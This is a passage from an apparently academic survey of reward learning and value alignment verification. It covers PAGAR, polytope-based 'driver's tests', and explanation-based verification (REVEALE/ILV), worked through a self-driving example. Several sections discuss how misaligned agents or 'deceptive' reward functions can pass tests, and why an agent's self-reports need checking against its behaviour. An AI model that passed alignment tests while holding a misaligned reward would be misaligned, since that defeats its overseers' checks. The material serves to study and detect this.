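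Large environments easily meet the condition. If more than 1/ε bad policies follow entirely separate paths, at least one of them must make up less than a fraction ε of the data, however the data is collected. With ε = 0.01, 101 separate ways of driving badly are enough. Fluri and colleagues find similar problems when training penalises a policy for deviating from a reference policy, a common precaution with language models.

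They also prove that if the data give every combination of state and action some probability, a sufficiently small average error guarantees low regret. However, the error may have to be very small. If the average error is ε and the rarest combination makes up a share p of the data, the error on that combination can be as large as ε/p, and the regret is at most 2ε/(p(1 − γ)). With 1,000 equally common combinations, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound guarantees regret below 10, a tenth of the highest possible return, only if the average error is below 0.00005.

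The negative theorem shows that a harmful reward with low error exists, but not that a learning algorithm will find it. In experiments by Tien and colleagues, ordinary training did produce such rewards.

### Separating acceptable from unacceptable policies

For many tasks, whether the agent succeeds matters more than the exact order of policies. Zhou and Li (2023), in *PAGAR*, call a reward aligned with a task if every policy with a high enough return under it succeeds and every policy with a low enough return fails. Policies in between may do either. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tighten this by requiring every acceptable policy to have a higher return than every unacceptable one.

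Suppose that roads A and B are acceptable, C is not, and the car always takes the same road. The reward (2, 3, 3, 0) meets the 2024 definition, even though the policy that maximizes it takes the second-best road. The reward (3, 0, 0, 2) fails that definition because it ranks C above B, but it meets the 2023 version because the policy that maximizes it takes an acceptable road.

Checking either definition requires knowing which policies are acceptable. Zhou and Li therefore collect all rewards under which the expert's demonstrations do nearly as well as the best policy, and look for a policy that does well under all of them, rather than trying to identify one aligned reward. Their training method, Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward (PAGAR), alternates between finding the reward in the set under which the current policy falls furthest short of the best achievable return and training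 that policy to reduce the shortfall. It uses a second policy's return in place of the best achievable return.

In an example from the 2023 paper, an agent must reach each of two states with a probability of at least one half. The reward function that best fits the demonstrations rewards only one of them, and its optimal policy reaches the other less than a quarter of the time. With a large enough set of rewards, PAGAR finds a policy that succeeds. On grid-world mazes, it learned good policies from ten demonstrations, and in some tests from one, with fewer training steps than the IRL methods it builds on. Its guarantee holds only if, among other conditions, the set contains an aligned reward and some policy does well enough under every reward in the set.

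The same idea applies to rewards that fit a ranking. In the driving example, the weights (−2, −1), (−3, 0), (0, −3) and (−4, 1) all fit the data. When a lone dog appears, always stopping loses at most 1 point under any of these weights, while never stopping loses up to 3, so stopping is the safer choice even though no ranking showed it. A policy that may randomise can reduce the worst-case loss to 0.75, the smallest possible, by driving on a quarter of the time. Adding the weights (−8, 5), which fit the rankings equally well, raises the worst-case loss from always stopping to 5. The worst-case loss from never stopping remains 3, so it becomes the better of the two fixed choices.

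## How can a few questions verify that an agent shares the intended reward?

PAGAR hedges across rewards because more than one can fit the data, and it has no way to identify the intended one. But the person who ranked the trips can question the finished agent and can often tell whether its answers are right. In the paper that defined ε-value alignment, Brown, Schneider and colleagues also worked out how to choose these questions. They compare the resulting test, which a person could give to any agent, to a driver's test.

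They state the problem as follows. For a tolerated loss ε, find the smallest set of questions such that

- an agent that loses more than ε from some state passes with at most a small, chosen probability;
- an agent that loses at most ε from every state fails with at most another small, chosen probability.

The loss is the shortfall in intended return. The test must pass good agents and also fail bad ones. Both conditions are necessary because a test with no questions passes every agent, and a test that nobody can pass fails every agent.

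### Which weights are acceptable?

Take the easiest case first. The tester can write down the intended weights w, and ε is 0, so the agent has to act optimally from every state. For each state s and action a, the tester calculates Φ(s, a), the expected feature counts if the agent takes a in s and follows the intended optimal policy from then on. The expected return of that choice is w·Φ(s, a). If a is the best action in s and b is a worse one, then

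w·[Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)] > 0

The tester checks whether the agent's own weights w′ satisfy the same inequality for every state and every worse action. Each inequality limits the weights to a half-space, as a ranked pair does. Brown, Schneider and colleagues call the region where all the half-spaces overlap the aligned reward polytope (a polytope is a region with flat sides).

If all the inequalities hold for w′, the agent never gains by departing from the intended policy for a single step. In a Markov decision process, this means it can't gain by departing for many steps either, so the intended policy is also the best one under w′.

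In the driving example, suppose the car can stop or drive on at each encounter and the rest of the trip is the same either way. Stopping adds nothing to the counts of P and D, the failures to stop for a pedestrian and for a dog. The three possible encounters give these conditions:

- pedestrian with a dog: w′_P + w′_D < 0
- pedestrian alone: w′_P < 0
- dog alone: w′_D < 0

The first condition follows from the other two, so the acceptable weights are those with both entries negative. The weights (−1, −5) are acceptable even though they are far from the intended (−2, −1), because they lead to the same actions. An agent can therefore pass the test without recovering the intended reward, which is one reason the test can be short.

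The inequalities must be strict. If the tester allowed equality, a reward of zero everywhere would satisfy all of them. The weights (−3, 0) would also pass, although they make stopping for a lone dog and driving on equally good. When two actions tie, an agent that acts optimally under its own reward may still choose the wrong one.

Ties in the intended reward can also let a misaligned agent pass the test. Suppose the intended weights on two features are (1, 1). At a junction, one road gives (1.5, 0) and the other leads to a choice between (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are equally good. If the tester's optimal policy picks (1, 0), the only inequality at the junction is 0.5w′₁ > 0. An agent with weights (1, 10) satisfies it but takes the second road to collect (0, 1), which is worth 10 to the agent and 1 to the person. The tester can catch this agent by writing the inequalities for every optimal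 policy instead of one.

This kind of test also applies only to the environment for which the tester calculated the counts. If a car must hit either a pedestrian or a dog, the intended weights (−2, −1) favour hitting the dog, while (−1, −5) favour hitting the pedestrian. To cover such cases, the tester has to add the condition w′_P < w′_D.

According to *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), the driver's test is especially relevant when a person and a robot do separate tasks within a joint job, because matching their reward functions is then not enough. In that paper's setting, the person and the robot had the same actions available, and matching the rewards was enough.

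### What the tester can ask for

How many questions the tester needs depends on what kind of answer the agent can give. Here k is the number of features.

| The tester asks for | Questions needed | Can the answers prove exact alignment? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's weights | 1 | Yes |
| The reward of single states | At most k | Yes |
| Expected returns | At most k(d_max + 1) | Yes |
| Preferences between trajectories | One for each inequality that the others don't imply | Yes |
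| Actions | Any number | No |

An agent that reports its weights answers everything at once, and the tester only has to put them into the inequalities.

If the agent instead reports the reward of a state, each answer gives one equation, R′(s) = w′·φ(s), where the features φ(s) are known. Asking about k states with linearly independent feature vectors gives k equations for the k unknown weights. The car has two features, so two answers are enough.

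Some agents store no separate reward but can estimate expected returns. The tester can then work backwards. The return expected from taking action a in state s is the reward of s plus the discounted return from the next state, so

R′(s) = Q′(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V′(s′)

Q′(s, a) is the agent's expected return if it takes a now and acts optimally by its own reward afterwards, V′(s′) is its expected return from the next state s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′. d_max is the largest number of next states that any action can lead to. Finding one reward therefore takes one question about Q′ and at most d_max questions about V′. With 64 features and at most four possible next states, that is up to 320 questions. The tester also needs to know the transition probabilities.

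Preferences are the least demanding answers that can prove alignment. The tester shows the agent two trajectories whose feature counts differ by the bracketed term in one of the inequalities. If the agent strictly prefers the correct trajectory, its weights satisfy that inequality. When outcomes depend on chance, the bracketed term contains averages, so there may be no pair of trajectories with the required difference. The tester may then have to ask about gambles instead.

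The number of preference questions depends on the shape of the region, so there is no simple limit in terms of k. Brown, Schneider and colleagues show that the number can be small, using an island gridworld in which the agent moves one square at a time. The reward is +50 for reaching the green square, −1 for each white square and −50 for each blue square, which stands for water. Two preference questions are enough to verify an agent here. One checks that the agent prefers going to the green square over visiting more white squares, and the other checks that it prefers white squares to blue ones.

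A simplified version shows why so little is needed. Let γ be 0.9 and let the agent start beside the green square, where the run ends. Going straight there has a return of w_green. Visiting two white squares first has a return of w_white + 0.9w_white + 0.81w_green. The agent prefers the direct route if

0.1w_green > w_white

The intended weights satisfy the first condition, since 5 > −1. An agent with +50 for green and +10 for white fails, because it earns more reward by walking around on white squares than by finishing. The second question compares two equally long routes, one crossing a blue square where the other crosses a white one, and checks that w_white > w_blue. If the shortest route from every land square stays on land, these two conditions guarantee the right behaviour wherever the agent starts on land, because the first makes longer routes worse and the second makes routes through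 water worse than equally long routes on land.

### When the agent can only show its actions

Many agents can't report a reward or compare trajectories. If somebody else trained the policy, the tester may only be able to place it in a state and watch what it does. The tester then learns that the chosen action is one of the agent's best, but not whether it's the only one. The car with weights (−3, 0) may happen to stop for a lone dog during the test and drive on the next time. An agent that is indifferent to everything and chooses at random between two actions passes a five-question test about 3% of the time. More questions lower that chance but never bring it to zero.

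Brown, Schneider and colleagues therefore treat action tests as heuristics and compare three ways of choosing the states:

- Critical states: ask wherever the best action is much better than the average one, by more than a chosen threshold.
- Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT): find a small set of demonstrations that would teach a learner all the inequalities, then ask for the agent's action at every state along them.
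- The black-box version of the polytope test: remove all inequalities that follow from others and ask only at the states that produced the remaining ones.

In the driving example, the gap between the best and the average action is 1.5 for a pedestrian with a dog, 1 for a pedestrian alone and 0.5 for a dog alone. With a threshold of 0.75, the critical-states test has no question about a lone dog, so a car with weights (−4, 1) passes even though it would drive at one. With a threshold of 0.4, this car fails, but the test also includes a redundant question about the pedestrian with a dog. On a large map, critical states can include hundreds of squares beside the same stretch of water.

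The black-box test has two questions here, one about the lone pedestrian and one about the lone dog. SCOT covers the same conditions but includes questions about every state along the way, including empty road. The extra questions make the test longer but give more chances to detect an indifferent agent.

An aligned agent should pass all three tests, because it takes only actions that are optimal under the intended reward. A misaligned agent can also pass any of them, partly through luck and partly because the inequalities assume that the agent follows the intended policy after its first action. Its actual choice depends on what it would do next under its own reward, so even a firm and correct choice doesn't prove that the corresponding inequality holds. Preference questions avoid this problem because they fix both trajectories from start to finish.

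In *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022) spent about two months writing their own implementation of the method and testing it in gridworlds, with additional actions and with rewards that are not linear in the features. They report high accuracy and low rates of both wrong passes and wrong failures with few questions. They didn't repeat the driving experiment. The original researchers answered their many requests for details, which makes the replication less independent but probably more faithful to the original method.

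### A test from a person's rankings

So far the tester has known the intended weights, but people who rank trajectories usually can't write them down. The tester can build the questions from their rankings instead. If a person ranks trip B above trip A, the tester asks the agent to compare the same two trips. The agent passes if it agrees with the person on every pair.

Many of these questions are redundant. Suppose the person ranks a clean trip above each of three others: one that fails to stop for a lone pedestrian, one that fails to stop for a lone dog, and one that fails to stop for both together. The differences in feature counts are (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, −1). The third is the sum of the first two, so any linear reward that gets the first two comparisons right also gets the third right. For larger sets of questions, the tester can use linear programming, a standard method for optimising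 a weighted sum under linear constraints. For a question with difference d, the tester finds the lowest value of w·d among all weights w that pass the other questions. If that value isn't negative, the tester can drop the question.

Brown, Schneider and colleagues tried this in a driving simulator with continuous positions and speeds. One test kept only 6 of the 100 original questions and made no mistakes. Collecting more than 50 questions improved accuracy only a little. In a pilot with labels from real people, accuracy was only 72%.

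Wrong labels are likely to be a problem with real people, because the agent has to agree with every answer. If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a perfectly aligned agent passes a 6-question test 74% of the time and a 100-question test 0.6% of the time. An aligned agent is more likely to pass a shorter test, but removing redundant questions tends to remove correct labels, which often follow from the others, and leave wrong ones, which usually contradict them. The remaining questions also tend to be close calls, which people are most likely to get wrong.

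One remedy is to leave out pairs of trips that the person considers almost equally good. This also suits a tester who tolerates a small loss, since an agent can rank such pairs differently without doing much harm. But leaving out too many pairs makes it easier for a misaligned agent to pass.

### Can one test cover every environment?

Each of these tests applies to one particular environment, but Brown, Schneider and colleagues prove that a fixed number of questions, using just two specially constructed test environments, can verify alignment across infinitely many environments that share the same reward function.

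The idea is easiest to see with gambles. We rescale the intended reward R so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1. In every other state s, the agent chooses between staying there forever and taking a gamble that puts it permanently in the best state with probability p or the worst with probability 1 − p. Under the intended reward, both options are equally attractive when p = R(s).

The first environment sets p below R(s) by a small amount δ in every state, so that an aligned agent stays. The second sets p above R(s) by the same amount, so that an aligned agent gambles. For a state with an intended reward of 0.7 and δ = 0.05, the agent should refuse a 65% chance of the best state and accept a 75% chance. If it does both, its own reward for that state must lie between 0.65 and 0.75 on the same scale. One more choice confirms that the agent prefers the best state to the worst.

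An agent that passes in every state has a reward within δ of the intended one everywhere. Its policy can lose at most 2δ/(1 − γ) in return in any environment with the same states. With γ = 0.99, returns range from 0 to 100, and a δ below 0.005 guarantees a loss below 1.

This test requires a lot of the tester, who has to know the intended reward of every state to within half a percent of the reward's range. Someone who knows that could give the reward function to the agent directly, though the test would still be useful for an agent that another company built. The tester also has to create environments in which a car can stay in front of a pedestrian forever or jump to the best state with a chosen probability, which is possible only in simulation. Each of the two questions requires the agent's complete policy, so the tester has to read one answer for every state, and there may be a million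 of them.

### Why the training rankings can't serve as the test

Questions drawn from the agent's training rankings are the easiest to obtain, but they can't show whether a reward that fits all those rankings is the intended one. Fitting a ranked pair means finding weights w′ for which w′·(Φ_B − Φ_A) > 0, and the test question about that pair checks the same inequality. A reward that fits every training ranking therefore passes every such question, even if it is not the intended reward.

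For linear rewards, some new questions are just as uninformative. If the difference in a new pair is a sum of differences from the training pairs, each multiplied by a positive number, the training data already determine the answer. The tester would drop exactly these questions as redundant.

The table shows how much higher the clean trip scores than the other trip under each of four rewards that fit the driving data, first in the recorded comparison and then in two new ones. A reward passes a comparison if the number is positive.

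| Weights (w_P, w_D) | Pedestrian with a dog | Pedestrian alone | Dog alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −1), as intended | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| (−3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| (0, −3) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (−4, 1) | 3 | 4 | −1 |

All four pass the first question, however often the tester asks it. Only the question about a lone dog separates the intended reward from (−3, 0) and (−4, 1), which give a car no reason to stop for a dog. The question about a lone pedestrian rules out (0, −3), which gives a car no reason to stop for a pedestrian. Asking whether it is worse to hit a pedestrian or a dog doesn't rule out (−3, 0) or (−4, 1), because both correctly rank hitting the pedestrian as worse.

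Failing a training question shows that the program didn't fit the data or that the rankings contradict each other, while passing one shows only that the fitting worked.

An alternative is to set some rankings aside before training and use them for the test. If an agent correctly answers 100 questions drawn at random from this unseen data, we can be 95% confident that it would get at most 3% of such questions wrong. But if only one encounter in a thousand involves a lone dog, an agent that gets all of those wrong can still be well within that limit. A random set of 100 encounters has a 10% chance of including a lone dog, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 encounters. The robots that Tien and colleagues trained failed even though their rewards did well on held-out rankings.

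Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, suggest holding out whole requirements as well as examples. In their framework, a requirement consists of a way to measure loss, a range of situations and the highest acceptable average loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to drive much as people do on ordinary roads and another to avoid collisions in hazardous situations. The second can count heavily in the evaluation even if such hazards are rare. Once the car meets the first requirement, imitating people more closely can't make up for failing the second.

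The learner trains on some requirements, and the tester then measures how much worse it does on newly drawn ones. The guarantee applies to an agent that was fixed before the evaluation began and tested on fresh examples throughout. Likewise, if engineers retrain an agent on the driver's test questions it failed, those questions become training data, and the next test needs new ones.

Such a general guarantee requires far more data than a polytope test. The score is the average squared amount by which the agent's loss exceeds the acceptable loss, with all losses between 0 and 1. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's simplest method uses 3,506 newly drawn requirements and 70,120 examples to estimate the difference in score between old and new requirements to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. With a more elaborate method, the number of examples grows more slowly as the required precision increases.

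A polytope test can work with only 6 questions because it relies on a stronger assumption, that the reward is linear in known features, which lets one answer settle many other cases. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua make no such assumption about the agent, so they have to sample. They acknowledge that choosing requirements that capture what people want remains an open problem, and in the driving example someone still has to think of the case of the lone dog.

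### What the proofs assume

The exact tests assume that the agent acts optimally under its own reward. A learned reward can pass every question while the policy trained on it behaves badly because the training failed, as Tien and colleagues found with their simulated running robot. Testing the agent's actions would probably catch this failure. But testing only the actions can also mislead, because the agent may act well in the test states for reasons that don't carry over to other states.

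They also assume that the tester and the agent describe states with the same features. If the tester's features leave out plastic bags, none of the inequalities accounts for them, and a car that brakes hard for every bag can pass. An agent that lacks a feature is easier to catch. A car that can't distinguish a lone dog from an empty road gives both trips in the dog question the same return and fails. If the features are a neural network's outputs, a tester usually can't apply one agent's polytope to another, because separately trained networks rarely have the same features. The tester can still ask both agents preference and action questions, but the proof no longer applies.

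Brown, Schneider and colleagues offer action heuristics and approximate tests for agents whose weights nobody can read. These make the method usable with many more agents, but passing them is evidence of alignment, not proof.

If the questions come from people's rankings, the test also assumes that people rank trajectories by return. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines what happens when they instead credit a state for what it may lead to. Suppose a car earns 10 for arriving home, which ends the trip, and 0 for everything else. With γ = 0.9, being one step from home has a value of 9 because the car can arrive on the next step. If a learner mistakes this value for a reward, the car can earn 9 at every step by waiting outside, for a discounted total of 90, but only 18 by going in. The paper proves that standard reward learning leads to severe misalignment in its main example,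 and adds that even slight confusion of means and ends can be enough.

New rankings from the same person might not reveal this error, because the same confusion could affect both the training and the test rankings. The test may then pass the car that waits outside and fail the one that goes in. Asking the person about complete trips instead of short clips should help, because a complete trip shows whether the car ever arrived.

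Truthful answers matter whenever the agent reports its own weights or preferences. With an ordinary reward network, the tester can instead run the network on both trajectories and compare the total rewards. If the agent produces its answers by a different process from the one that controls its actions, the answers may be wrong even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive, and the tester has to check them against its behaviour.

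Later work has often used other checks. Trinh and colleagues, one of whom was first author on the driver's test paper, argue that people find it hard to inspect a policy or a learned reward, so they have the robot assess itself. Besides the limit on loss described earlier, they propose a criterion that may be easier to apply: whether the robot very probably outperforms a known policy, such as a safe but mediocre one, by a chosen margin.

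Karnan (2024), in *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, devotes a background section to value alignment verification but evaluates several of his own robots by how far they stray from a path a person demonstrated. He measures this with the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other. This measure requires no reward function and works on a physical robot. But a robot can stay close to the demonstrated path for the wrong reasons, and the distance would reveal this only if the route included a situation where those reasons would lead it off that path.

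## How can explanations of the reward serve as test answers?

Behaviour alone may not reveal why an agent acts as it does, so in REVEALE the tester asks for the reasons directly. Each question has the form "explain the reward at state s", where s comes from the ranked trajectories. The agent answers with the reward it gives to s and a feature attribution, which lists how much each feature of s contributed to that reward. The tester then approves or rejects the explanation.

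Mahmud and colleagues require the tester to be able to tell which features make a state good or bad, but not to know every situation missing from the data. Someone who sees that dogs have no effect on the car's reward can object even if they have never thought about a dog crossing the road alone. The alternative is to put the car on the road and collect data on whatever it does wrong, which is slow, expensive and often dangerous.

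### The test loop

The algorithm, iterative learning and verification of reward (ILV), works as follows:

1. Fit a posterior to the ranked trajectories with Bayesian REX and take the most probable reward function.
2. At each test state, show the tester this function's reward and attribution.
3. If the tester approves, store the attribution as the correct answer for that state.
4. If the tester rejects it, ask for the correct attribution. If the tester can't supply one, draw another reward function from the posterior, show its attribution for the same state, and ask which of the two is closer to the right reasoning. If the tester can't decide, show more alternatives.
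5. If any test failed, recalculate the posterior from the rankings and all the feedback so far, take the new most probable reward function, and return to step 2.

With D for the ranked trajectories and C for the feedback, the posterior in step 5 is

P(R | D, C) ∝ P(C | R) P(D | R) P(R)

P(D | R) is the Bradley-Terry likelihood. P(C | R) is zero if the reward function R breaks any of the tester's conditions, and the same constant otherwise. R must reproduce every stored attribution exactly, and for each choice between two attributions, its own attribution must be closer to the one the tester preferred. Reward functions that meet all the conditions keep their relative probabilities from the rankings.

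The explanation-consistent reward set contains all reward functions whose attributions the tester approves at every test state. ILV searches for a reward function in both this set and the data-consistent set. Mahmud and colleagues call a reward function deceptive if it gives accurate rewards on the training data but would fail in new situations. Such functions pass the ranking test, and the explanation test is meant to remove them.

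*REVEALE*, a workshop paper by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein from the same year, describes a slightly different loop. The demonstrator also acts as the tester and may decline to give feedback. The feedback defines the prior instead of a second likelihood, but the program multiplies the two factors either way. More importantly, the program scores every reward function it tries on how probable the rankings are under that function and how well its explanations agree with the feedback, then returns the function with the best score.

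As written, this rule can return a reward function that the tester has rejected. The program first tries the function that fits the rankings best, so a later function can at most tie with it on the first number. If the approved function fits the rankings even slightly worse, the program keeps the first function. The conference version has no scores and stops when a reward function passes every test.

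### Three kinds of attribution

REVEALE can use any of three standard methods to attribute a reward to features.

The **gradient** gives the rate at which the reward changes as each feature increases while the others stay fixed. For a linear reward R(s) = w·φ(s), the gradient is the weight vector w in every state.

A **saliency map** is the absolute value of the gradient. It usually highlights the pixels that most affect a model's output for an image. It shows how strongly a feature affects the reward, but not whether the feature raises or lowers it.

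**LIME**, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It approximates a complicated model near one input with a simple one. *Induction of Non-Monotonic Logic Programs to Explain Boosted Tree Models Using LIME* (2018) sets out the steps:

1. Make many copies of the input and change their features at random.
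2. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the more it resembles the original.
4. Fit a weighted linear regression to the outputs. The largest coefficients are the explanation.

If the reward is linear, the regression recovers w, so LIME and the gradient agree. Otherwise they can differ, because the gradient describes the reward at one point and LIME describes it across a neighbourhood. LIME also chooses the copies at random, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) counts among the sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

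### A test on the driving example

Suppose the tester picks a recorded state in which the car fails to stop for a pedestrian with a dog, so P = 1 and D = 1. The table shows the answers under four reward functions that all fit the rankings, and the reward each would give for failing to stop for a lone dog.

| Reward function | Reward at test state | Gradient (P, D) | Saliency | LIME | Lone dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
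| −2P − D, as intended | −3 | (−2, −1) | (2, 1) | (−2, −1) | −1 |
| −3P | −3 | (−3, 0) | (3, 0) | (−3, 0) | 0 |
| −2P + D | −1 | (−2, +1) | (2, 1) | (−2, +1) | +1 |
| −3PD | −3 | (−3, −3) | (3, 3) | (−2, −2) | 0 |

If the car has learned the weights (−3, 0), its reward at the test state is −3, as intended, so asking for the reward alone would not reveal the error. The attribution shows that the whole penalty comes from the pedestrian, and a tester who cares about dogs will reject that attribution. The tester can find the error this way even though no recorded trip includes a dog without a pedestrian.

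A saliency map would also expose this error, but it would be (2, 1) for both the intended weights (−2, −1) and the weights (−2, +1), which reward the car for driving at lone dogs. The ranked trips don't rule out (−2, +1) either, because those weights still make failing to stop for a pedestrian with a dog worse than stopping. A tester who sees the map learns that dogs affect the reward and may assume that the car is penalized for driving at them.

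The last reward function penalises the car only when a pedestrian and a dog are both present. Its gradient at the test state is (−3, −3), because removing either one changes the reward by 3. LIME gives (−2, −2) if it uses all four combinations of P and D, with half weight for those that differ from the test state in one feature and a quarter for the one that differs in both. Either answer suggests that the reward function gives dogs at least as much weight as intended, and a tester who checks only that both numbers are negative would approve it, even though it gives the car no reason to stop for a dog alone.

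A second test state, a recorded trip where the car stops properly, reveals the problem. P and D are both 0 there, so the gradient of −3PD is (0, 0) instead of the intended (−2, −1). One test state is enough for a linear reward because the gradient is the same at every state, but for other rewards the choice of states can determine whether the car passes.

Mahmud and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their version of the example by adding a third feature, for a person together with a dog. The reward that penalises only the combination is then linear, with all its weight on that feature, and the gradient shows this immediately. The workshop version lacks this feature, so its linear rewards can't represent the error.

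The 2024 follow-up *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, gives a sample answer with a reward of −0.1 and feature attributions of 0.25 for the pedestrian, 0.15 for the dogs, 0.5 for the two together and 0.1 for other objects. The attributions add up to 1, so they are presumably shares of influence, not gradients. The tester has to notice that 0.15 is too little for dogs, and the paper doesn't define a pass mark. It allows an automated critic to replace the tester and compare explanations using a similarity measure, but the critic needs a correct explanation to compare them with.

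### Why old states can provide new information

Rankings of the recorded trips don't determine how the −3 is divided between the pedestrian and the dog. An attribution for the same states shows the two weights separately, so the tester can judge the division as well as the sum.

For a linear reward, the dog's entry in the gradient is

w_D = R(1, 1) − R(1, 0)

This is the difference between failing to stop for a pedestrian with a dog and failing to stop for the pedestrian alone. The second situation isn't in the data, so a tester who approves the entry is also judging a situation that nobody recorded. In a linear reward, a dog has the same effect whether or not a pedestrian is present, so the reward R(0, 1) for a lone dog follows. In the reward −3PD, the dog's effect depends on whether a pedestrian is present, which is why the explanation at (1, 1) was misleading.

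The gradient also covers features that never occur in the data. In one REVEALE experiment, the training data come from a grid world without lava. The rankings therefore don't constrain the lava weight, but it still appears in the gradient at every recorded state, where the tester can correct it. The same applies to a car that has learned to stop for plastic bags. But the agent must have a separate input for each feature, because attribution can't split a single input such as "pedestrian with dog" in two.

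The new information comes from the tester, so the tester has to know more than someone who only ranks trips. The tester has to recognise good weights, which is easier than writing them down but probably harder than comparing two trips.

Mahmud and colleagues claim that the driver's test by Brown, Schneider and colleagues can't check performance in new situations. This seems too strong, because a tester who thinks of the lone dog can include a question about it, and an agent that reports its weights reveals the same division as a gradient does. REVEALE's advantages are that the tester doesn't have to think of the missing case first and that the feedback corrects the reward, whereas the driver's test only detects the error.

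### What a choice between two explanations establishes

Suppose the tester rejects (−3, 0) but can't supply the right numbers. The agent draws another reward function from the posterior, say (−1.5, −1.5), and the tester chooses between the two. For linear rewards, Mahmud and colleagues measure closeness by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two weight vectors. The similarity to the intended weights is 0.95 for (−1.5, −1.5) and 0.89 for (−3, 0), so the tester prefers the new explanation.

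Let ê₁ and ê₂ be the preferred and the rejected attribution, each scaled to length 1. The remaining weights must satisfy

w·(ê₁ − ê₂) > 0

This is a half-space, as it is for a ranked pair of trajectories. In the example, its boundary lies midway between the two explanations, and a dog must now count for more than 0.41 times as much as a pedestrian. That removes three-eighths of the directions that fit the rankings, including (−3, 0) and (−4, 1), but leaves (0, −3), under which pedestrians don't matter.

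If the tester next rejects (−1.5, −1.5) and prefers (−1.9, −1.1), the dog must count for between 0.41 and 0.77 times as much as the pedestrian, a range that includes the intended ratio of 0.5. Every remaining reward function makes the car stop for a lone dog and for a lone pedestrian.

When rewards are linear and the explanations are gradients, each explanation is a candidate weight vector. Choosing one explanation over another therefore always rules out the losing candidate, because the boundary between the two vectors separates them.

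The method also assumes that the tester and the agent measure closeness in the same way, and it can go wrong if they don't. Suppose the tester has to choose whether (−3, 0) or (−1, −2) is closer to the intended weights. By cosine similarity, the first is closer, at 0.89 against 0.80. But a sensible person might well choose the second, because a car with those weights stops for both pedestrians and dogs. The program would then infer that the weight for dogs is more than 0.62 times the weight for pedestrians, which excludes the intended ratio of 0.5.

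Approval can have a similar effect. A tester who accepts (−1.5, −1.5) as good enough fixes the ratio at exactly one to one, because ILV stores an approved attribution as the correct answer. The car will behave well in ordinary traffic, but if it can't avoid both a pedestrian and a dog, its reward won't favor avoiding the pedestrian. If the tester then rejects the same numbers at another test state, no linear reward can satisfy both pieces of feedback.

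### The four propositions

**Every solution lies in both sets.** According to the first proposition, as β goes to infinity, every reward function outside the intersection of the two sets ends up with probability zero. For the explanations this is nearly true by definition, since the loop stops only when the tester approves all of them. For the rankings, an infinite β means that people never make mistakes. (A reward function that gives both trajectories of a pair the same return keeps a likelihood of one half for that pair however large β is, but exact ties are negligible if the weights can take any value.)

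The proposition doesn't show that the loop will stop. Each choice between two explanations leaves a range of possible weights, so a tester who insists on the exact weights could go on choosing forever. If some of the rankings are wrong, the two sets may not overlap.

**One exact gradient removes all ambiguity.** The gradient of a linear reward is its weight vector, so a tester who supplies the correct gradient has supplied the reward function. This amounts to asking for the weights, as in the shortest version of the driver's test, except that now the tester has to give them. Someone who can do that doesn't need inverse reinforcement learning. Mahmud and colleagues describe this as the ideal case and expect such feedback to be hard to collect outside simple domains. With cosine similarity, the program uses only the gradient's direction, so the reward's overall scale remains unknown, but this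 doesn't affect which policy is best.

**A few random choices remove most of the ambiguity.** The third proposition says that to remove x% of the reward functions on average, it suffices to have

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

choices between random pairs of gradients. This is the halving formula that Brown and colleagues derived for ranked trajectories, which is far too optimistic with two features but much closer with 64.

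However, ILV takes one explanation from the most probable reward function and the other from the posterior, rather than choosing at random, so both usually fit the rankings and the earlier feedback. ILV could therefore be faster than the formula suggests, because the boundary always passes between two candidates that are still possible, whereas a random boundary may miss the remaining region. It could also be slower, because two similar candidates may both lie near the edge of that region. The proposition doesn't show which effect is larger. It also assumes that every answer is correct, and under ILV's strict rule a single wrong answer can permanently exclude the intended reward.

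**One exact saliency map leaves at most 2^d possible weight vectors**, where d is the number of features, because the map gives the size of each weight but not its sign. For the map (2, 1), these are (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The rankings exclude the first two, which leaves the intended weights and the reward function that encourages driving at dogs.

A single strict ranking excludes half of the possible combinations of weight signs, because a weight vector and its opposite can't both fit it. With 64 features, that still leaves up to 2⁶³, or about nine billion billion, but this is a large improvement on the infinitely many weight vectors that the rankings alone allow. Further rankings can reduce the number, but only if the trajectories differ in the right features. A saliency map may be enough if the tester's only doubt is which of several features the agent relies on, and the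 rankings make the direction of that feature's effect obvious.

### Training a neural network on explanations

For a neural network, estimating the posterior accurately would take too much computation. Mahmud and colleagues instead look for the single network that minimises

L = L_D + λL_E

L_D is the T-REX ranking loss, which is small when the network ranks the recorded trajectories correctly. L_E measures how far the network's explanations are from the feedback, and λ sets the weight of L_E. With λ = 0, the method is ordinary T-REX.

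If the tester has supplied correct attributions, L_E is the sum of the distances between them and the network's own attributions. If the tester has chosen between two attributions, each choice adds

−log [exp(−αD₁) / (exp(−αD₁) + exp(−αD₂))]

D₁ is the distance from the network's attribution to the preferred attribution, and D₂ is the distance to the rejected one. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with closeness to the tester's choice replacing return and α replacing β.

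The next table shows both losses for the driving example, with α = β = 1 and straight-line distance. The first choice is (−1.5, −1.5) over (−3, 0), and the second is (−1.9, −1.1) over (−1.5, −1.5).

| Weights in the network's explanation | Ranking loss, one pair | Explanation loss, first choice | Explanation loss, both choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 0) | 0.049 | 2.23 | 2.68 |
| (−1.5, −1.5) | 0.049 | 0.11 | 1.13 |
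| (0, −3) | 0.049 | 0.11 | 1.13 |
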